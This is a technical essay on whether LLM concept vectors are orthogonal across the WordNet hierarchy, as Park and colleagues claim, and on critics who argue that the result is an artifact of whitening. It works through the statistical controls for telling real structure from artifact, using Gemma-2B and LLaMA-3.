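Here that is (0.5, 0) = (0.25, 0.25) + (0.25, −0.25). Taking the dot product of both sides with the mammal vector gives 1 on the left, because by part (a) the dot product of the animal and mammal vectors equals the animal vector's squared length. The first term on the right is also 1, so the second term, the dot product of the siblings divided by a positive number, must be 0.

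Adding a third kind of animal seems to fix this. Take animal = (2, 0, 0), mammal = (2, 2, 0) and bird = (2, 0, 2), so that mammal − animal and bird − animal are orthogonal. The siblings then have a cosine of 0.5, as Park and colleagues expect. Theorem 4 still holds exactly if "dog" sits at (2, 2, −2), "robin" at (2, −2, 2) and "trout" at (2, −2, −2). The −2 in the last entry of "dog" cancels the animal component that it shares with birds, which makes its projection on the bird vector zero.

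But the concept "warm-blooded animal" covers the words for mammals and birds. The rescaled mammal and bird vectors add up to a vector that has a dot product of 1 with exactly these words, so this concept has an exact representation too. The argument above, with "warm-blooded animal" in place of "animal", again implies that mammal and bird are orthogonal. They aren't, so part (a) fails for mammal and warm-blooded animal. Under Definition 2 any set of words can be a parent, including the union of any two categories. If the theory held exactly for all such sets, every pair of concepts without common words would be orthogonal, so mammal and bird would be orthogonal just as mammal and furniture would.

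The expected similarity between siblings therefore fits an approximate version of the theory. Suppose "dog" sits at the mammal vector, (2, 2, 0). Its dot product with the bird vector is then 4, half of the 8 for a word at the bird vector, such as "robin". Steering towards birds would raise the logit of "dog" half as much as that of "robin", which strictly violates Definition 3. A test on words drawn at random from the whole vocabulary would barely detect this, because few of them name animals. We would need to test mammal words against the bird vector to distinguish the exact version from the approximate one.

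### What the argument assumes

Park and colleagues prove Theorem 8 only for exact representations, which they don't expect gradient descent to find. They expect the projections of a concept's words to scatter around $b_w$ and those of other words around 0, with a spread small compared with $b_w$.

A count of equations supports them. An exact animal vector in Gemma-2B would have to give all animal words one projection and all other words another, which is 256,126 equations for 2,048 unknowns. Also, in 2,048 dimensions, at most 2,048 non-overlapping categories can have exact vectors at once if some words belong to none of them. Definition 2 counts every single word as a category, so most of the 256,128 words cannot have exact vectors.

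Small deviations from orthogonality matter more the harder one steers. If the dot product with the animal vector is 4.4 for "dog" and 3.6 for "eel", adding the vector once multiplies the odds of "dog" against "eel" by about 2.2. Adding it five times multiplies them by about 55. Definition 3 covers every steering strength α, so a nearly orthogonal vector that passes at small α fails at large α.

The theorem's value also depends on its definition of clean steering, which concerns odds. In their 2026 paper on softmax geometry, Park and colleagues use a different ideal. After "He is my", a change from male to female should move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave the probability of "friend" unchanged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "father" has probability 0.600, "mother" 0.001 and "friend" 0.399. We then add a male ⇒ female vector that lowers the score of "father" and raises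 the score of "mother" by equal amounts. When the two are equally likely, the probability of "friend" has risen to about 0.89, even though the vector has left its score unchanged, as the 2025 theory requires.

The argument does not explain why training, which rewards good predictions and involves no steering, would produce such vectors. Park and colleagues write that they do not seek to justify the existence of linear representations, only to understand their structure if they exist. They cite *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* and its account of gradient descent to explain why directions exist, but Theorem 4 also requires every animal word to lie equally far along the animal direction.

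Vectors that steer cleanly are orthogonal under a suitable inner product, but orthogonal vectors need not steer cleanly, and orthogonality can have other causes. Nava and Wyart, who regard the orthogonality as something Park and colleagues postulate for functional reasons, build word vectors from co-occurrence statistics alone, with no requirement about steering. In their model, the difference between the child and parent vectors is close to orthogonal to the parent vector, but not exactly so, even without noise.

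## Tests on WordNet in Gemma and LLaMA-3

Most of Gemma's words cannot have exact concept vectors, so a test can only measure how closely a real model approximates them. Park and colleagues tested Gemma-2B on hundreds of WordNet categories and repeated most of the tests on LLaMA-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2024.

### From synsets to word sets

Park and colleagues built a word set for every noun and verb synset, adding plurals for nouns, tenses for verbs, and capitalised and lower-case versions. They kept a synset only if at least 50 of these forms were single tokens in Gemma's vocabulary, which left 593 noun synsets and 364 verb synsets. Where a synset had only one child, they merged the two.

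The threshold removes most of the bottom of the hierarchy. Of the eight synsets on the chain from dog to animal, only carnivore, mammal, chordate and animal remain as separate concepts. The others either had too few words or merged with a neighbour. The animal branch has fifteen concepts, including bird, reptile, ungulate and domestic animal. There is no concept vector for "dog", so these experiments test whether the model represents a carnivore as a kind of mammal, but not whether it represents a dog as a kind of mammal.

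A category could also pass the fifty-token threshold with only thirteen different nouns, because "dog", "dogs", "Dog" and "Dogs" count as four tokens.

### Estimating a concept vector

Following Theorem 4, Park and colleagues looked for a direction along which a category's words lie far from the origin but close to each other. They used a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for finding the direction that best separates groups of points. If $g_w$ is the whitened vector of a word drawn at random from the word set of w, their estimate is

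$$\bar\ell_w = \big(\tilde g_w\cdot \mathbb{E}[g_w]\big)\,\tilde g_w, \qquad \tilde g_w = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g_w)^{\dagger}\,\mathbb{E}[g_w]}{\big\|\mathrm{Cov}(g_w)^{\dagger}\,\mathbb{E}[g_w]\big\|}$$

The calculation multiplies the average of the category's word vectors by the inverse covariance matrix, which reduces the components along which these words differ. (The dagger marks a pseudo-inverse, which also works for matrices that have no ordinary inverse.) Scaling the result to length one gives the direction $\tilde g_w$, which is then multiplied by the average projection of the category's words on it.

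The covariance matrix is hard to estimate reliably. In Gemma-2B it has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and a small category has only 35 words left to estimate them from after 30% are set aside for testing. The differences among 35 words span at most 34 dimensions, so the estimated variance in the other 2,014 is zero, although new words from the category would vary there too.

For example, suppose a category in two dimensions contains only "dog" at (2, 2) and "eel" at (2, −1). Both words have the same first coordinate, so a good concept vector should point along that axis. But the pseudo-inverse ignores that direction because the variance along it is zero.

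| Method | Direction | Projection of "dog" | Projection of "eel" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-inverse of the raw covariance | (0, 1) | 2.00 | −1.00 |
| Average of the two words | (0.97, 0.24) | 2.43 | 1.70 |
| Covariance shrunk halfway | (1.00, 0.08) | 2.16 | 1.91 |

The last row uses shrinkage, which here mixes the estimated covariance matrix half and half with one that has the same variance in every direction. Park and colleagues used the Ledoit–Wolf method, which chooses the proportions from the data. With full shrinkage, the estimate would point along the average of the words. They also tried the plain average and found that words scattered more widely around their expected projections.

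### Words left out of the fit

To check whether these vectors generalise, Park and colleagues estimated each one from 70% of the category's words and projected the remaining 30% onto it. They divided each projection by the length of the vector, so the theory predicts 1 for words in the category and 0 for all others. For most noun categories, the average was close to 1 for the held-out words and close to 0 for random words.

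The method guarantees part of this result. The training words average exactly 1 because of how the estimator sets the vector's length, and the whole vocabulary averages exactly 0 on any vector because whitening subtracts the mean. Only the average for held-out words is informative. It fell to about 0 when Park and colleagues shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, so the result depends on which vector belongs to which word.

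This result may depend partly on spelling. Park and colleagues don't describe keeping forms of the same word together when they split a category. If they split at random, a held-out "dog" with three other forms has about a 97% chance that at least one of them is in the training set. This overlap could make even a meaningless category look real. Suppose a category contains unrelated nouns, each in four forms, with a cosine of 0.5 between forms of the same noun and 0 between all other pairs. If three forms of each noun are in the training set and the concept vector is a plain average, the held-out form projects to 3 × 0.5 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 0.75. The 0.5 is an invented value, but the problem is real, and the shuffled control can't detect it because shuffling also separates "dog" from "dogs". Splitting by noun instead of by token would fix this.

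The first version of the paper, from June 2024, gave weaker evidence. Park and colleagues held out 20% of the words and included no shuffled control in the main text. Their error bars showed the standard error of each average, which shrinks as a category grows and is a poor measure of how far individual words scatter. The later version shows the standard deviation.

### Similarity follows distance in the hierarchy

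Park and colleagues expect siblings such as mammal and bird to have similar vectors. To test this, they measured the shortest path between every pair of noun concepts in WordNet (one step for a parent and child, two for siblings) and compared it with the cosine between the concepts' vectors. Concepts that were close in WordNet had visibly higher cosines in Gemma-2B, and the same pattern appeared for verbs and in LLaMA-3. They present this evidence as a pair of heatmaps and give no correlation coefficient, so it is hard to say how closely the cosines track distance.

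After shuffling, a parent and its child still have similar vectors because they share words. If the concept vectors are plain averages of random vectors, and a child has n of its parent's N words, their cosine is about √(n/N). A child with 50 of its parent's 200 words would have a cosine of about 0.5 with its parent, whatever the words mean. In 2024, Park and colleagues cited the high similarity between mammal and animal as evidence that the geometry reflects the hierarchy, but shuffled vectors produce this kind of similarity too.

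Mammal and bird are different because they share few words, if any. After shuffling, the cosines between siblings fell to nearly zero, as expected for unrelated vectors in 2,048 dimensions. So the similarity between siblings in the real model comes from the word vectors themselves. Word forms can't explain the similarity either, since "dog" and "dogs" are both in the mammal set.

This result supports the idea of a shared animal component, but it fits only the approximate version of the theory, because exact concept vectors for mammal and bird would be orthogonal.

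### Changing the odds between words

Park and colleagues also tested whether adding a concept vector changes only the intended concept. They took the contrast plant ⇒ animal, scaled its vector to length one, and calculated how much adding it would change the log-odds between each plant word and each animal word. They did the same for pairs of a mammal word and a reptile word, whose log-odds should not change. They report means and standard deviations over all word pairs for three such comparisons, all for Gemma-2B.

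| Contrast added | Change for its own pairs | Contrast that should not change | Change for those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant ⇒ animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal ⇒ reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid ⇒ solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal ⇒ food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist ⇒ contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete ⇒ player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

A change of 5.13 in the log-odds multiplies the odds of an animal word against a plant word by about 170. The average change between mammals and reptiles is close to zero, as the theory requires.

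Under Definition 3, however, adding the vector should leave the odds between any two animals the same, so the change should be close to zero for every pair, not just on average. A standard deviation of 1.22 means that the odds for a single pair typically shift by a factor of about 3.4 in one direction or the other. If the changes are roughly normally distributed, one pair in ten shifts by a factor of more than seven. Adding the vector therefore makes some mammals much more likely relative to some reptiles, and others much less likely.

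The spreads in the last column, 1.22, 1.54 and 1.14, are about what a meaningless vector would produce. Whitening gives the vocabulary a standard deviation of 1 along every direction, so for any vector of length one, the change in log-odds between two random tokens has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

A more serious problem is that Park and colleagues estimated these vectors from all the words in each category and then tested them on the same words. In a space with 2,048 dimensions, this can produce large effects by chance. If we shuffle the vectors and take two sets of n₀ and n₁ words, their averages will be about √(2048/n₀ + 2048/n₁) apart, which is the largest average change any unit vector can produce between them. With 150 words in each set, the distance is 5.2, about the same as the reported change for plants and animals. Shuffled vectors would also give an average change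 near zero for mammals and reptiles, because being included in the estimate would affect all animal words about equally.

Two sets with the minimum of 50 words each would be about 9 apart after shuffling. The changes for solids and contestants are larger, so overfitting alone is unlikely to explain them. We can't judge plants and animals without the sizes of their word sets, which Park and colleagues don't report. They also don't report a shuffled version of this test. Repeating the test with held-out words would remove the doubt. I expect a substantial effect would remain, since held-out words do project close to 1 on their concept vectors.

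The calculation also uses no prompts or generated text, because the change in log-odds between two tokens is the same in every context. In a sentence about parking, where plants and animals are both very unlikely, multiplying the odds of an animal over a plant by 170 may not lead the model to name an animal. The test shows how the unembedding vectors are arranged, but it doesn't show how the model would behave when steered.

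### How far the results extend

The replication on LLaMA-3 covers the held-out projections and the cosines, but not the changes in log-odds. It includes about 400 noun concepts, versus about 600 for Gemma, probably because LLaMA-3's vocabulary is half as large and fewer synsets reach 50 words. Park and colleagues describe the findings as largely analogous to those for Gemma, including the near-zero cosine between a parent's vector and the child–parent difference. Both models are fairly small and date from 2024, so their agreement doesn't show whether much larger models arrange their vocabularies the same way.

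All these tests use only single-token words, which favours common ones, and only the final layer.

WordNet adds some noise because 1,421 of its 82,115 noun synsets have more than one parent. "Dog", for example, is under both canine and domestic animal, so the dog words count towards both carnivore and domestic animal. Park and colleagues don't explain how they chose among the parents. Nava and Wyart chose the parent that placed each synset deepest in the hierarchy, and reconnected paths that ran through words they had excluded. This produces a single tree, but synsets two steps apart in it may be four steps apart in the original.

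*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* raises a different objection to word sets, which is that a list of birds leaves out what makes them birds, such as having feathers and laying eggs. To test attributes directly, its author, Bo Xiong, built five datasets from WordNet, covering animals, plants, food, events and cognition, and had GPT-4o decide which attributes apply to each word. This adds information that WordNet lacks, but the test then measures one language model's geometry against another's judgements.

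## The artifact view: whitening in many dimensions makes unrelated concepts orthogonal

In September 2024, three months after the first version of the 2025 paper, a post on the forum LessWrong, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, tested that paper's method on meaningless categories. The original code produced much the same pictures for lists of unrelated objects as it had for animals. In December, Satvik Golechha, Lucius Bushnaq, Euan Ong, Neeraj Kayal and Nandi Schoots expanded the post into *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, which adds a theoretical argument. The critique also appeared in the blog post track of ICLR 2025, the machine learning conference that published the original paper. The ICLR version calls the orthogonality results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces", which would mean that they reveal nothing about what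 a model has learned.

### Emotions, nonsense and an untrained model

Park and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 write lists of animal words and checked the lists by hand. Their scatter plots show every token in the vocabulary projected onto the plane that contains the animal and mammal vectors. If the animal vector runs along the horizontal axis, hierarchical orthogonality places the tip of the mammal vector directly above the tip of the animal vector.

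Golechha and colleagues ran the same code with the same settings on different words. They used ChatGPT to list words for six emotions: joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. The joy list includes "mirth", "bliss" and "relief", and the sadness list includes "anguish", "nostalgia" and "melancholy". They plotted the words with sadness on one axis and all emotions combined on the other. The joy words scattered around zero on the sadness axis, although Golechha and colleagues had expected them to cluster at a negative value because joy and sadness are opposites.

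They then made five nonsense categories of roughly a hundred objects each, one of which contains "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". The plot looked orthogonal again, and the nonsense categories formed simplices too. Finally, they returned to the animal words and replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with a random, untrained matrix. The same geometry appeared, even though a random matrix contains no information about animals.

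The result from the untrained matrix is the most damaging of these. The nonsense lists are a less clean test because ChatGPT filled them with things one can picture. Although the division into five lists is arbitrary, together they come close to the real category of concrete objects.

The plotting code also guarantees some of what the plots show. A reader pointed out under the December post that the mammal words are used to estimate both the animal and mammal vectors, so they land in the upper right corner automatically. The reader also noted that the original code seems to remove the mammal vector's component along the animal vector before using it as the vertical axis. If so, the axes are perpendicular for any word lists. Only the position of the mammal vector's tip tests the theory, and a cosine measures that better than a cloud of points.

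### Should joy and sadness be opposites?

"Joy" and "sadness" fit many of the same sentences, such as "The letter filled her with", so a model that predicts well should often score both highly. It couldn't do this if their vectors pointed in opposite directions in whitened coordinates, because every hidden state that gave "joy" a positive score would give "sadness" a negative one. The average token vector is zero in these coordinates, so the average token score is also zero, and a negative score would put "sadness" below the average token, even though many tokens are word fragments or pieces of code.

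The theory doesn't predict that joy and sadness are opposites either. By Theorem 4, words outside a category have a projection of zero on its vector, and joy words are outside sadness. If joy and sadness share an emotion component, as Park and colleagues would expect of siblings, joy words should project above zero. However, the plot's vertical axis seems to leave out the emotion component. On that axis, with six emotions of equal size, the exact theory puts joy words a fifth as far below zero as sadness words are above it, a shift small enough to be easily missed in a scatter plot. Random vectors give the same pattern on average, so the joy result fits both the theory and the critique.

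Golechha and colleagues also object that if opposites are orthogonal, one can't steer a model both ways along a single direction. This is true of the sadness vector, since subtracting it makes sad words rarer without favouring joyful ones over the rest of the vocabulary. But the difference between the joy and sadness vectors can still steer the model both ways. The mammal and bird vectors in the earlier two-dimensional example were also orthogonal, and adding bird − mammal favoured "robin" over "dog", while subtracting it would do the reverse.

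Another of their complaints is harder to answer. The framework identifies concepts through single tokens, and it is unclear which tokens would define "sycophancy" or "truthfulness".

### When there are at least as many dimensions as tokens

The theoretical argument starts with a vocabulary of k tokens in d dimensions, where d is at least k. If the token vectors are linearly independent, some linear map sends them to mutually perpendicular vectors, and whitening is such a map. To see this, write the vectors as the rows of a matrix X, with singular value decomposition $X = USV^\top$. Whitening without centring turns X into $\sqrt{k}\,UV^\top$, and the dot products between the new rows are

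$$(\sqrt{k}\,UV^\top)(\sqrt{k}\,UV^\top)^\top = k\,UU^\top = k\,I$$

Every token is now at a right angle to every other, whatever the vectors were before. (The proof in the December post confuses a dot product, which is a number, with a matrix, but its conclusion is right.)

Golechha and colleagues illustrate the consequence with six tokens, a to f, in six dimensions. They declare a, b and c to be "bleggs" and d, e and f to be "rubes". Among the bleggs, a is a "lant", b a "nant" and c a "blip". The hierarchy is pure invention, and they claim that parts (a), (b) and (c) of Theorem 8 hold for it anyway. As the concept vector for blegg they use the sum a + b + c, and for lant simply a. If the token vectors have length one, part (a) fails with these vectors, but it holds if we replace each sum with an average:

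| Part of Theorem 8 | Dot product | With sums | With averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | blegg · (lant − blegg) | 1 − 3 = −2 | 1/3 − 1/3 = 0 |
| (b) | blegg · (lant − nant) | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1/3 − 1/3 = 0 |
| (c) | (blegg − rube) · (lant − nant) | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1/3 − 1/3 = 0 |

With sums, the angle in part (a) is about 145 degrees. The mistake is the length of the blegg vector. Under Definition 5, a concept vector's dot product with each of its words must equal its squared length. The sum has a squared length of 3 but a dot product of only 1 with word a. For the average, both numbers are 1/3. The average is also what the estimator of Park and colleagues returns for blegg here once it uses shrinkage. The example is therefore sound if the average replaces the sum.

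The result also holds for any nested word sets. When the token vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the parent's vector, which is the average of its words' vectors, has the same dot product with each of those vectors, and therefore with any average of them. The child's vector and the parent's own vector are both such averages, so the parent's vector is perpendicular to the difference between them.

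Part (a) still holds exactly after centring, the other half of the whitening step. Subtracting the average makes the six token vectors add up to zero, so they fit into five dimensions and can't all be perpendicular. Whitening then gives every pair of tokens a cosine of −0.2. If we scale the token vectors so that each has a squared length of 5, blegg's dot product with lant and its own squared length are both 1, as part (a) requires.

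### Gemma has 125 tokens for every dimension

The exact argument fails for Gemma-2B because it has 256,128 tokens but only 2,048 dimensions. Golechha and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the argument still holds approximately, because the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma implies that the number of nearly orthogonal vectors a space can hold grows exponentially with its dimension. An invented hierarchy should then satisfy Theorem 8 up to errors of order 1/√d, or about 0.022 for Gemma-2B.

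The artifact view is correct for random vectors. If the entries are normally distributed and the concept vectors are plain averages, the parent's vector and the child–parent difference are statistically independent, so their cosine has the same distribution as the cosine of two random directions. Park and colleagues derive a similar cancellation in an appendix.

But the cancellation requires nested word sets as well as many dimensions. Suppose the vectors for "animal" and "mammal" were orthogonal and of equal length. The dot product of the animal vector with mammal − animal would be minus the animal vector's squared length, and the angle between them would be 135 degrees. High dimension makes unrelated concepts nearly orthogonal, but it makes a parent vector orthogonal to the difference between the child and parent vectors only if the child's words also count towards the parent.

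Golechha and colleagues say that a convincing result would have to be clearly smaller than 1/√d. This standard is hard to meet because estimating vectors from a few dozen words creates errors of about that size, even if the underlying structure is perfect. A more practical approach is to look for conditions under which random vectors would give an angle far from 90 degrees, as Park and colleagues did in their later controls.

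Whitening gives the vocabulary a variance of 1 in every direction, so in 2,048 dimensions the average squared length of a token vector is 2,048, and a typical length is about 45. A vector of length one has a typical dot product of 1 with a random token, and dividing by 45 gives a typical cosine of 0.022. This holds for any unembedding matrix, trained or random, provided the token vectors have similar lengths. To this extent, whitening makes unrelated tokens nearly orthogonal by default.

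However, this figure is an average over about 33 billion pairs of tokens, so it hardly constrains the related pairs. If 500 animal tokens all had cosines of 0.5 with one another, they would account for only about 0.2% of the average squared cosine. Whitening fixes the 2.1 million entries of the covariance matrix, but the unembedding matrix has 525 million entries, so related tokens can still have similar vectors. In Gemma-2B, sibling concepts do have similar vectors, and the similarity disappears when the vectors are shuffled. If the model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening would have removed that similarity too.

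Sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild vectors from a learned dictionary, provide evidence on whether whitening destroys meaning. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) found meaningful features with whitened unembedding vectors, but features with no apparent coherent meaning with unwhitened ones. The paper's example is not very persuasive, because the two strongest features for "Queen" without whitening both respond to forms of "king". Nava and Wyart report that their conclusions about hierarchy in Gemma-2B hold similarly with and without whitening. This counts against the idea that whitening creates the whole geometry, although Park and colleagues found that the right angles in their results disappeared without it.

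Related words also weaken the argument from random vectors, because their similarity can keep the parent's vector and the child–parent difference from being orthogonal. As an invented example, suppose a parent has 200 tokens and a child has 50 of them. Any two of the child's tokens have a cosine of 0.3 and all other pairs have a cosine of 0.1, as they might if mammals were more alike than animals in general. If the concept vectors are plain averages, the cosine between the parent's vector and the child–parent difference is 0.31, about fourteen times the chance level. So a near-zero cosine in a trained model doesn't follow from high dimension and nested sets alone.

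The estimator may also produce right angles, a possibility the posts do not discuss. Park and colleagues' estimator shrinks the components along which a category's words differ. For animals, one such component is the difference between mammals and other animals. Shrinking it pushes the animal vector towards a right angle with that difference, at least for the words used in the fit.

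## Controls that separate semantic hierarchy from artifact

Park and colleagues and their critics agree that in Gemma-2B, after whitening, the cosine between a parent's concept vector and the child–parent difference is close to zero for most WordNet concepts. To find the cause, one has to work out which cosine each explanation predicts and then find a setting where the predictions differ.

The first version of *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, posted by Park and colleagues in June 2024, supported orthogonality with heatmaps but included no comparison against shuffled words or wrong parents. The heatmaps measured the angle between two successive steps down the hierarchy, such as mammal − animal and carnivore − mammal, rather than the angle between a parent's vector and the step down to its child. Park and colleagues wrote that the other right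 angles follow straightforwardly from the one they measured, but this inference is incomplete. A parent's vector is the sum of all the steps that lead down to it, plus the vector of the most general concept at the top, and right angles among the steps don't determine the angle between a step and that top vector.

After the critics published their first post in September, Kiho Park, the paper's first author, conceded in a reply that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines. In October Park and colleagues posted a second version with new controls, so every control for orthogonality in the published paper came after the critique. The critics expanded their argument in December in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. They cited the orthogonality theorem by its number in the revised paper but did not discuss the new controls.

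### What a cosine of zero requires

Write w for the parent's vector and z for the child's. The parent's vector is at a right angle to z − w when w·z equals w·w. It helps to divide one by the other:

$$s = \frac{w\cdot z}{w\cdot w}, \qquad \cos(w,\,z-w) = (s-1)\,\frac{\|w\|}{\|z-w\|}$$

The number s is how far the child's vector extends along the parent's direction, divided by the parent's length. In the earlier example, with animal at (2, 0) and mammal at (2, 2), s is 1 and the cosine is 0. If mammal were at (1, 2), s would be 0.5 and the cosine −0.45, and at (3, 2), s would be 1.5 and the cosine +0.45.

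To pass the test, the child's vector has to contain the parent's vector exactly once. A child's vector fails if it has nothing in common with the parent's, or too much.

### A parent chosen at random

If near-orthogonality in 2,048 dimensions were the only effect, s would be 0 and the cosine would be −‖w‖/√(‖w‖² + ‖z‖²). For vectors of equal length this is −1/√2, or about −0.71, which corresponds to the 135-degree angle from the previous section.

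Park and colleagues tested this by replacing each concept's parent with a randomly selected concept and computing the same cosine. The resulting cosines were far from zero. They should also vary a good deal, because concept vectors differ in length. If concept vectors are plain averages of unrelated word vectors, smaller categories have longer vectors. A child of 50 words with a random parent of 200 words should then give a cosine of −0.45, and a child of 200 words with a random parent of 50 words should give −0.89.

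Park applied the same reasoning to joy and sadness. The critics had plotted the joy words without estimating a vector for joy, so Park estimated both vectors from their word lists. The cosine between joy and sadness was 0.22. The cosine between sadness and sadness − joy was 0.68, or −0.68 for joy − sadness, the order that the hierarchy test uses. That is close to the −0.71 for two unrelated vectors, so sadness and joy − sadness are not orthogonal, unlike animal and mammal − animal.

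This rules out the simplest version of the artifact view, in which high dimension alone produces the zero cosine. It doesn't rule out the version with bleggs and lants, because a random parent has a different meaning from the true one and its word set no longer contains the child's words. Either difference could produce a cosine far from zero.

### Nested sets of meaningless words

Shuffling the word vectors removes their meaning but keeps the nesting. When Park and colleagues did this, the cosine stayed close to zero, as the critics' argument predicts. They explain why in an appendix.

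Take their example of a child set with "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and a parent set that adds "France", "scientist" and "diamond". Treat the six vectors as random draws with variance 1 in every direction. Each then has a squared length of about d, the number of dimensions, and the dot products between different vectors are small by comparison. If concept vectors are plain averages, the parent's vector is one sixth of the sum of all six. The child's vector is one third of the sum of the first three, so the child–parent difference is

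$$z-w = \tfrac{1}{6}(\text{dog}+\text{sandwich}+\text{running}) - \tfrac{1}{6}(\text{France}+\text{scientist}+\text{diamond})$$

In the dot product with the parent's vector, each of the child's three words contributes +d/36 and each of the other three contributes −d/36. The total is zero. For a child with $N_a$ words and a parent with $N_b$ more, the same calculation gives

$$(z-w)\cdot w \approx \frac{N_b}{N_a(N_a+N_b)^2}\,N_a d - \frac{1}{(N_a+N_b)^2}\,N_b d = 0$$

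The value of s is 1 regardless of the sizes of the sets or which words the child contains, as in the example with bleggs and lants.

The critics' plots all use nested word sets too, so the parent's vector is by construction at a right angle to the difference between the child's and parent's vectors.

Both sides agree that nested sets count as a hierarchy under Park and colleagues' Definition 2. Park and colleagues reply that they are interested in natural semantic hierarchy. Supporting that reply requires a test in which nesting does not guarantee the result.

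### Separate samples for parent and child

Their test estimated each concept's vector from 70% of its tokens, sampled independently for each concept. About 30% of the words used for the mammal vector are therefore missing from the sample for the animal vector, even though all of them are under animal in WordNet.

For shuffled vectors, a word in the parent's sample has a projection of 1 on the parent's vector, in units of that vector's length. A word outside the sample has a projection of about 0, since it is another random vector. Only 70% of the child's words are in the parent's sample, so s falls from 1 to 0.7.

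The cosine also depends on the lengths. Let the parent have N tokens and the child a share r of them. The parent's average has a squared length of d/(0.7N), or 1.43 d/N, and the child's has 1.43 d/(rN). The dot product between them is d/N. Substituting these gives

$$\cos(w,\,z-w) \approx \frac{-0.43}{\sqrt{1.43\,(1.43/r-0.57)}}$$

This is −0.16 for a child with a quarter of its parent's words and −0.24 for a child with half of them. Random variation is about 0.02, so the shift should be easy to see.

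When Park and colleagues used separate samples, the shuffled vectors no longer gave cosines near zero, while the real vectors' cosines stayed close to zero. They note that a cosine of −0.2 is substantial in a space with this many dimensions. By the formula, −0.2 corresponds to a child with about 38% of its parent's words, which is plausible because a WordNet category needed at least 50 tokens to be included.

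They ran the same controls on the angle between successive steps of the hierarchy, which had appeared as a right angle in the June heatmaps. The table gives the predictions for both angles. In the sampled case, each child holds between a quarter and a half of its parent's words.

| Vectors and word sets | s | Parent and child–parent difference | Two successive differences | Park and colleagues' result in Gemma-2B |
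|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact concept vectors | 1 | 0 | 0 | Near 0 with all words and with 70% samples |
| Unrelated concepts, equal lengths | 0 | −0.71 | −0.50 | Far from 0 |
| Shuffled vectors, all words | 1 | 0 | 0 | Near 0 |
| Shuffled vectors, separate 70% samples | 0.7 | −0.16 to −0.24 | −0.17 to −0.27 | About −0.2 for the parent and difference, clearly negative for successive differences |

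Only the 70% samples distinguish a trained model's vocabulary from a shuffled one. When all the words are included, the expected cosine is zero for both exact concept vectors and meaningless nested sets, so the June heatmaps would have shown much the same right angles for a shuffled vocabulary.

The pattern was the same for WordNet's verbs and for LLaMA-3. Nava and Wyart later repeated the measurement on Gemma with 70% samples and also found cosines concentrated near zero, though not exactly at it. Their baseline used the wrong parents, so it shows that unrelated vectors don't explain the result, but it doesn't rule out nesting as the cause.

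### How much the 70% split can detect

The calculation for shuffled vectors also tells us what the real vectors did to pass. Suppose the parent's vector gives a projection of 1 to the child's words inside its sample and h to those outside it. Then

$$s = 0.7 + 0.3\,h$$

For shuffled vectors, h is 0. For s to stay near 1 in the real model, h must be near 1, so the animal vector must apply to held-out mammals about as well as to the ones it was fitted to. Park and colleagues had already shown something close to this when they projected held-out words onto their concept vectors and got averages near 1. The orthogonality result under the split therefore largely repeats their held-out result, measured one child concept at a time.

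The measure s is also not very sensitive to how well a vector carries over. A vector that carried over only half as well as it should (h = 0.5) would still have s = 0.85.

Word forms can close much of the remaining gap, as they can in the held-out test. In the earlier invented category of unrelated nouns, forms of one noun have a cosine of 0.5. A missing token has on average 2.1 of the other three forms of its noun in the sample, which gives h ≈ 0.51 and s ≈ 0.85. For a child with a quarter of the parent's words, the predicted cosine is −0.08, compared with −0.16 for shuffled vectors, so word forms alone move the cosine about halfway to passing.

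The cosine of 0.5 is a guess, and real categories may depend less on spelling. But to tell −0.08 from 0, we would want the average cosine over all concepts and its spread. Park and colleagues published the cosines only as curves over about 600 concepts.

### What averaging guarantees

Some of the zero is built in even without random vectors. Suppose concept vectors are plain averages and the children divide up the parent's words without overlap. The parent's vector is then the average of the children's vectors, weighted by their sizes:

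$$w = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{N}\,z_i \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sum_i \frac{n_i}{N}\,(z_i-w)\cdot w = 0$$

So the dot products between the parent's vector and the differences between each child's vector and the parent's average to zero for any data. If the mammal vector extends further along the animal direction than the animal vector does, some other child's vector must extend less far. The useful measurement is how far each child's dot product is from zero.

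In the last section's invented example, a child with 50 of its parent's 200 tokens had a cosine of 0.31 because its words were unusually alike. If the other 150 tokens form a second child, its cosine is −0.31. A paper that reported only the average over the two children would give a cosine of 0, a perfect right angle, although neither child is at a right angle.

WordNet's child categories don't divide their parents exactly, because some words belong directly to the parent, small categories fall below the 50-token threshold, and a few words appear under several siblings. Park and colleagues also used their discriminant estimator instead of plain averages. When a category has fewer words than the space has dimensions, and the words' vectors are linearly independent, some direction gives all of them the same projection, whatever they mean. The estimator favours such directions, and if every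 animal word has the same projection, so does every kind of animal. A small spread in projections across child categories is therefore weak evidence of semantic hierarchy when it is measured on the words used for fitting.

With real vectors, however, nested word sets alone don't guarantee cosines near zero. Park and colleagues used complete, nested sets when they repeated the test without whitening, and the cosines were not close to zero. In whitened coordinates, the children of one parent have similar projections. The cause could be meaning, the estimator, or the more even spread that whitening gives the vocabulary. A shuffled version of the unwhitened test would help separate these explanations, since random vectors in nested sets should give an average cosine of zero with or without whitening.

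### Stronger controls

A better control would fit the parent and child vectors on sets with no words in common. Each parent's nouns would be split into two halves, with all forms of a noun kept together. The parent's vector would be fitted on one half, and the child's vector on the child's words in the other half. For shuffled vectors, s would then be 0, and the predicted cosines would be −0.45 for a child with a quarter of the parent's words and −0.58 for a child with half. The gap between shuffled and ideal vectors would be more than twice as wide as with 70% samples, and word forms could no longer narrow it.

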